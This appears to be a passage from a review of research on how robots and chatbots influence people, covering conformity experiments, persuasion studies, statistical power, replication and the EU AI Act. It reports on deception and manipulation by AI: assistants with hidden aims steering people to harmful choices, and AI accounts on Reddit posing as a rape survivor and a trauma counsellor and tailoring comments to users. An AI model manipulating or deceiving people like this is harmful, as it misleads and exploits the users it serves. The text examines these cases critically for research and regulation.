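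A dissenting AI may protect people by making them less likely to follow another AI's harmful advice. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, a sceptical AI companion made the persuading chatbot less effective, and in Tsuchiya and Baba's, people followed a panel of AI advisers less often when one adviser disagreed. Neither experiment used advice that was meant to harm people. Dissent would also make people less likely to follow good advice, so it protects them only if the dissenter is right often enough.

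### Does experience help?

Experience seems to help when people find out that they were misled, as players did in the picture game with three toy robots. Sabour and colleagues' participants faced three problems in a row and learned the best answers only at the end. They made no fewer harmful moves in later problems about purchases, and possibly more in later emotional ones (p = .06).

The second situation is probably more common outside the laboratory. Someone who follows an assistant's advice to buy an overpriced fitness tracker may be happy with it and never learn that a cheaper one would have suited them better. Training could supply the missing feedback by letting people talk to a manipulative assistant and then showing them what it was trying to do. To see whether this helps, researchers would have to test people weeks later with both an honest and a manipulative assistant, because training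 that made people distrust both would have the same flaw as the bias warning.

### What would a legal ban require?

As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. That description fits Sabour and colleagues' assistants better than "subliminal" does, because the assistants used ordinary sentences that anyone could read.

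A regulator enforcing such a rule would need evidence that the AI used a prohibited technique, that this changed what people did, and that the change was likely to harm them significantly. The experiments each provide only part of this evidence. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics and measured decisions that people thought involved real money, but the promoted options were not harmful. Sabour and colleagues used harmful options, but nobody lost anything.

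Evidence about vulnerable people is weaker still. For ethical reasons, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, who may be among those most in need of protection. They reported that people with low self-esteem made more harmful choices about purchases, but they tested 27 personal and background factors for each kind of problem and found one significant result in each, about what chance would produce.

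The requirement of significant harm may also miss losses that are small for each person. If a shopping assistant cost ten million users €5 each, its owner could gain €50 million without seriously harming any one of them. Akbulut and colleagues say that low-level harm is worth studying partly because it can add up in this way. They also argue that developers should measure manipulative tactics as well as outcomes, because developers can observe a model's behaviour before releasing it.

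Researchers could get closer to the evidence a regulator needs by giving participants £5 to put into one of two savings plans, one of which always pays less, and refunding any losses afterwards. One group would have a neutral assistant, and a second would have one that openly earns a commission on the worse plan. The third group's assistant would hide the commission but say only true things, and the fourth group's would hide it and be free to use any tactic. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much more people lose when the commission is hidden, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much the other tactics add to that loss.

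## How reliable are these findings?

Chatbot studies have included far more people than robot studies, but they have mostly measured what people say straight after a conversation. Robot experiments have the advantage of usually measuring what people do, but many have only about 20 people per group, and other teams have repeated very few of them. When researchers repeated one of the experiments behind the CASA hypothesis as closely as possible with new participants, they did not reproduce the original result. There is little evidence from everyday life for either robots or chatbots.

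### The main studies side by side

| Study | People | Compared with a human source? | Outcome | Direct replication by another team | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues, lines | 60 adults, 43 children | Adults only | Answers said aloud | None known | None |
| Salomons and colleagues (2018), picture game | 30 | No | Changed answers | None known | None |
| Cormier and colleagues, renaming files | 27 | Yes | Whether people kept working | One, with a different robot | None |
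| Grzyb and colleagues (2023), shocks | 40 | Yes | Buttons pressed | None known | None |
| Robinette and colleagues (2016), mock fire | 42 | No | Exit chosen | None known | None |
| Lin and colleagues, three elections | 5,954 | No | Ratings and voting intentions | None known | Over a month |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, British issues | 76,977 | No | Ratings | None known | One month |
| Sabour and colleagues, hidden aims | 233 | No | Ratings of imaginary choices | None known | None |

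Only three of these experiments included a human source, each with 20 people or fewer per group.

Follow-ups are more common in chatbot research, perhaps because online participants are easy to survey again. The longest follow-ups mostly concern political opinions. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, followed people for 18 weeks after a conversation with an AI. Some overall change persisted, although by the seventh week only narrative arguments still had an effect.

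Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, is also common in chatbot research. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three preregistered experiments, and *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports one with 25,982 people and 24 models. Vollmer and colleagues' paper mentions no preregistration, but Cao and colleagues preregistered their recent experiments on robot leaders.

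Preregistration matters because researchers can analyse the same data in many ways. *Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022) gives the example of someone who runs five tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Missing data are a problem in both fields. Leichtmann and colleagues examined nine meta-analyses of human-robot studies, most of which reported that the original papers left out basic statistics. Vollmer and colleagues, by contrast, published the answers of every adult and child, so anyone can check whether a few very compliant children produced most of the effect.

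### What can 20 people per group show?

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Vollmer and colleagues calculated that their study of 60 adults, in three groups, had a power of .78 to detect an effect of f = 0.4, where f is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of individuals within a group. Their study of 43 children had a power of just over .71 to detect an effect of d = 0.8, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within a group.

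They call these effects "medium to large", but by the usual conventions both are large. A medium effect is f = 0.25 or d = 0.5. With 60 adults, the power to detect f = 0.25 is below .4, so the experiment would probably miss an effect of that size.

If the standard deviation of people's errors on the 12 critical trials is three, d = 0.8 means 2.4 extra errors, or 20 percentage points more conformity, and d = 0.5 means 1.5 extra errors, or 12.5 points. A standard test comparing 20 people who sit with robots and 20 who sit alone would detect a real increase of 20 points about 69% of the time and one of 12.5 points about 34% of the time. To detect an effect 80% of the time, researchers need 64 people per group if d = 0.5 and 394 per group if d = 0.2.

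The adults' results are more informative than this calculation suggests, because the 20 who sat with robots made only six errors in total on critical trials. But people differ a lot in how readily they yield, as Asch's students did, so a group of 20 can easily include nobody who is prone to yielding.

Only 20 adults faced the robots in Plymouth, so the study could have missed a minority who conform often. The whole group made only six errors, which means nobody yielded on more than half the trials. Finding no such person among 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 17% for their share of the population. Suppose one adult in ten would copy the robots on every critical trial and the other nine never would. Average conformity would then be 10%, not far below the 12% of critical answers that matched the human confederates in Plymouth. Yet a random group of 20 would have a 12% chance of including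 none of these conformists (0.9²⁰).

### Why small positive studies exaggerate

Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. Leichtmann and colleagues report median samples of 21 to 37 people in the meta-analyses that provided a median. They expect most true effects in this field to be small, and they cite an average correlation of 0.21 (equivalent to d = 0.43) across a century of social psychology research.

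With 20 people per group, a difference is statistically significant only if the measured effect size (d) is at least 0.64. If the true effect is 0.43, about three-quarters of experiments will find nothing significant, and the others will overestimate the effect by at least about 50%. The average significant result will be about 0.83, almost twice the true effect. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will see an exaggerated effect even when every researcher is honest.

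In 2015, a large project repeated 100 psychology studies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 97% of the original studies had found significant effects, but only 36% of the replications did, and the replications' effects were about half as large.

Among the robot studies, the 23-point gap between groups in the 2018 picture game is probably exaggerated, because each group had only 15 people. The follow-up with 63 people makes it more believable that robots had some influence, but the true gap could be much smaller. The mock fire result is less likely to be exaggerated because all 26 people followed the robot, and even the lower end of the confidence interval is high.

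### Few teams have repeated the robot experiments

The file-renaming study has the best replication record of the robot experiments in the table. A Polish team repeated it with a different robot and again found that fewer people obeyed the robot than the human, though the gap was smaller. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* also repeated its own experiment in a second population, with the same overall result.

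The evidence on Asch's task is stronger for adults than for children. The earlier New Zealand experiment independently supports Vollmer and colleagues' finding about adults, but no similar experiment seems to support their finding about children. Qin and colleagues called Vollmer and colleagues' findings incomplete, but they tested a different situation, in which the robot was in the minority, so their experiment doesn't show whether the original result would replicate.

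Other replications of human-robot studies are not encouraging. One team's main finding was that people trust a robot more when they are involved in its actions, according to *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023). Leichtmann and colleagues report that the team doubted its study of 42 people and ran it again in three ways, with 140, 200 and 396 participants. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the results, and the team concluded that the finding had been a false positive.

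Three teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico had more success, reproducing a psychological effect that arises when someone shares a simple task with a partner, in this case a robot. They had also planned to test how people perceived the robot, but two of the teams lost the data. Leichtmann and colleagues accept that there are too few replications to estimate how often findings about human-robot interaction can be replicated.

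Chatbot experiments are difficult to replicate exactly because companies change or withdraw their models. Researchers have instead run similar experiments with other models, and several teams have found that a conversation with a chatbot shifts opinions on policy. That general result looks solid, but the explanations for it are less certain. Telling a model to use facts made it more persuasive in the British experiments but not across the newer models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested.

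None of the studies in the table seems to have been retracted. This is only weak reassurance, since journals rarely retract a paper just because its result was a fluke. Some papers could use a correction. For example, the 2018 picture-game paper probably labels its pressure scale the wrong way round, and the figures in Sabour and colleagues' abstract differ slightly from those in their results.

### Do people still treat computers as social actors?

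The politeness experiment, one of the best-known tests of the CASA hypothesis, had only ten people in each condition. A computer taught them some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching, and then they rated it. It scored 5.6 on the study's index when people gave their ratings on that same computer, and 4.5 when they used an identical one in another room. This is a very large effect, at about d = 1.6.

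Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts and questions (*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, 2023). Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about d = −0.37 to 0.31, which rules out an effect even a quarter as large as the original.

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, few people had used a computer that praised anyone, whereas today's students have grown up with such computers. This would contradict CASA's claim that the response is automatic.

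The replication can't distinguish the novelty explanation from a simpler one, that the original result was a false positive or greatly exaggerated. Heyselaar supports the novelty explanation by sorting earlier studies by how new the technology was. But this sorting counts text chatbots as familiar in 2003, and robots as new in 2016 but familiar by 2021. Without a measure of novelty chosen in advance, almost any pattern of results would fit the explanation.

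There are also reasons not to dismiss CASA on this evidence alone. Heyselaar points out that participants may have assumed the two computers shared data, in which case they might have been polite on both. The experiment tested only politeness, while CASA covers many other social responses.

Most other tests have also gone against CASA. Leichtmann and colleagues describe an experiment that tested 107 people for the same kind of politeness towards a humanoid robot and found no significant effect. *One size fits all?* reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

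*"Superhuman" Robots in Teams* (2025) retested another early claim. Nass and colleagues (1996) had argued that people treat a computer as a teammate if their results depend on each other. When 260 people worked with a robot in the new experiment, this dependence had no effect on how much they conformed to it, but they conformed more when the robot displayed enhanced mental abilities. This fits the view that people follow machines mainly because they seem competent.

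### Hidden operators, novelty and unusual participants

In many robot experiments, a hidden person controls the robot. An operator who knows the hypothesis may push some participants harder than others, and one who improvises makes the robot behave slightly differently with each participant. A robot controlled this way may also be better at conversation than any autonomous robot of its time. The Plymouth experiment avoided these problems because software ran the robots' scripted behaviour.

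Novelty can distort results even when the robot works by itself. Heyselaar cites studies in which children learned more from a robot tutor at first but lost the advantage after three weeks, and another study in which people found a chatbot less likeable and believable with each conversation. Most influence experiments last less than two hours, so they test people while the machine is still new to them. People might follow a robot less once the excitement fades, or more once they learn that its advice is good.

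Trust in the university and a wish to help the researchers would raise obedience to both humans and robots, so they affect the overall rates more than the comparison between the two.

Leichtmann and colleagues note that many human-robot studies rely on students or people from rich Western countries. This matters because human conformity varies between cultures. Vollmer and colleagues suggest testing whether people in collectivist cultures yield more to robots, but the main experiments have not tested this.

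The chatbot studies recruit more varied participants online, but LLMs now make fake responses harder to detect. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that researchers used to catch careless or automated participants by asking for written answers, which LLMs can now produce. In a persuasion experiment, an automated participant could hold a fluent conversation with the researchers' chatbot and then report a change of mind. Nobody knows how often this happens. Payments and follow-up donations don't solve the problem, because a program can click on those too.

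### Can a robot on a screen stand in for a real one?

Many researchers use videos or virtual robots because they are cheaper than physical ones. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of studies that compared these with the same kind of robot in the room. It reports 34 studies, but this total seems to add together the studies for each of three outcomes (12, 12 and 10), so a study that measured more than one outcome would be counted more than once.

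| Outcome | Average effect of the robot's format (correlation) | 95% confidence interval | Variation beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the robot seemed | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% |
| Social presence | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% |
| Engagement | −0.19 | −0.42 to 0.04 | 75% |

None of these effects is statistically significant, and Esterwood and colleagues conclude that robots on a screen or in virtual reality are "viable alternatives" to physical ones. But a lack of significant differences does not show that the formats are equivalent. Even if correlations within 0.1 of zero were too small to matter, all three intervals would extend beyond that range. Results also vary widely between studies, so an average close to zero could hide real differences in both directions.

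The meta-analysis by Esterwood and colleagues did not measure conformity, obedience or persuasion. It cites an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, in which physical robots did better on objective measures but not on people's ratings. Esterwood and colleagues found no such difference for engagement, but only five studies used objective measures. The evacuation experiments also give reason for caution, because far more people followed robots in a real building than in a virtual office.

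Researchers can check an online result in the real world. Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Vid2Real HRI*, showed 385 people first-person videos of a robot that needed help getting through a door, then tested two of its four behaviours in person with 26 people. The results agreed. However, they had used the online results to choose the sample size for the in-person test, which assumes that the effect is as large in person. If the effect was smaller in person, the second test would have had less power than they thought.

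### What does the meta-analysis of chatbot persuasion show?

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, asked whether LLMs persuade people better than humans do. They found seven suitable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates of the difference. LLMs and humans were about equally persuasive on average, with a difference of g = 0.02 (g is a version of d corrected for small samples). The paper's preprint gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

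This average combines very different experiments, and about 76% of the variation between their estimates could not be explained by chance. Seven of the 12 estimates came from people reading a single message rather than having a conversation, and five involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Almost half of the participants were in one study, the Yale comparison of Claude with a video and campaign advertisements. Hölbling and colleagues' result therefore does not contradict the later finding that chatbots beat elite debaters in text conversations.

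They also tested whether the model, the type of conversation or the subject explained the variation. None was significant by itself. Together the three explained about 82% of the variation, but a statistical model with several factors can easily overfit 12 estimates. Their data suggest that the setting matters, but are weaker evidence about which features matter.

Two tests for publication bias gave different results. Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report systematically different effects, was significant (p = .018). The other, which estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in, added none. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of bias is low, but both tests are unreliable with so few estimates. Hölbling and colleagues also excluded four papers because the published statistics were incomplete and their authors did not supply enough of the missing data.

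The meta-analysis does not estimate how much LLMs change people's minds compared with no persuasion. The large individual experiments are better evidence for that question.

### From paid participants to real life

Participants in chatbot experiments get paid to read every message and usually lose the payment if they leave early. In real life, people can close the window, check a claim or ask a friend, but they may also trust an assistant they have chosen more than one a researcher gives them. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate a chatbot's influence. For political campaigns, though, the difficulty of getting people to talk to the chatbot clearly reduces its effect.

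The gap matters even more for evacuation robots. Wagner points out that real emergencies frighten and confuse people, so designs based on a misleading simulation could put evacuees at risk.

A few robot studies took place outside the laboratory, such as the one in Sydney in which a robot blocked an exit. *Robots in the moral loop* followed 62 military cadets through a three-month course, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. The study lasted much longer than most robot experiments, but the cadets were still doing coursework, and the group with a human adviser was small.

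Participants in the best-known field experiment with chatbots didn't know they were taking part. In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been testing AI on its members. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another AI guessed the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts so that the comment could be tailored to them.

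Members of the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. The moderators had complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said it would review such studies more strictly. After the moderators made the experiment public, Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

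The experiment was more realistic than most, because people were discussing opinions they had chosen to post and nobody was paying them. But the comparison with humans was unfair, because human members chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, while the researchers' system tried to persuade every time. The system's invented life stories could also explain some of its success, since a claim to have lived through something can persuade people without a better argument. People who post in this forum have asked others to change their minds, so they may be unusually open to persuasion.

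Researchers could run a similar experiment with consent. Forum members would agree that some comments over the next year may come from AI, without being told which ones. Researchers would then randomly assign each post to receive a comment from either an AI or a skilled human, with no false identities, and ask the posters about their views again months later. Knowing that AI might be present could make people more suspicious, but that suspicion would affect both kinds of comment.

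### How quickly do the results date?

Results about a particular chatbot can go out of date before they appear in print. Hölbling and colleagues finished their literature search in May 2025 and published in December. By August, newer chatbots had outperformed a campaign advertisement on immigration, which the model in the Yale study had not done. An update can also make a model more persuasive without changing its name, as the two versions of GPT-4o showed.

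People's responses to chatbots may also change over time. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated most of a 2019 study on chatbots that write in a conversational, humanlike style. The style still gave people a stronger sense of dealing with someone, but the replication was only partly successful, and the effects were generally smaller. Better chatbots may have raised people's expectations, or the original study may have overestimated the effects.

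The robots in the Plymouth experiment could name a line but not explain their choice, whereas a robot with an LLM can now argue with anyone who disagrees. The experiment is still good evidence about how people respond to small robots that disagree without giving reasons, but it is poor evidence about robots that give them, as the teenagers who gave up a correct geometry solution suggest.

Findings about how people weigh advice should last longer than any one model's persuasion score. Researchers could test this by repeating the same experiment every year with the newest chatbot and an unchanged older open model. If the older model became less persuasive, people would probably have become harder to persuade. If it stayed equally persuasive while the newest chatbots became more so, the technology would have improved.
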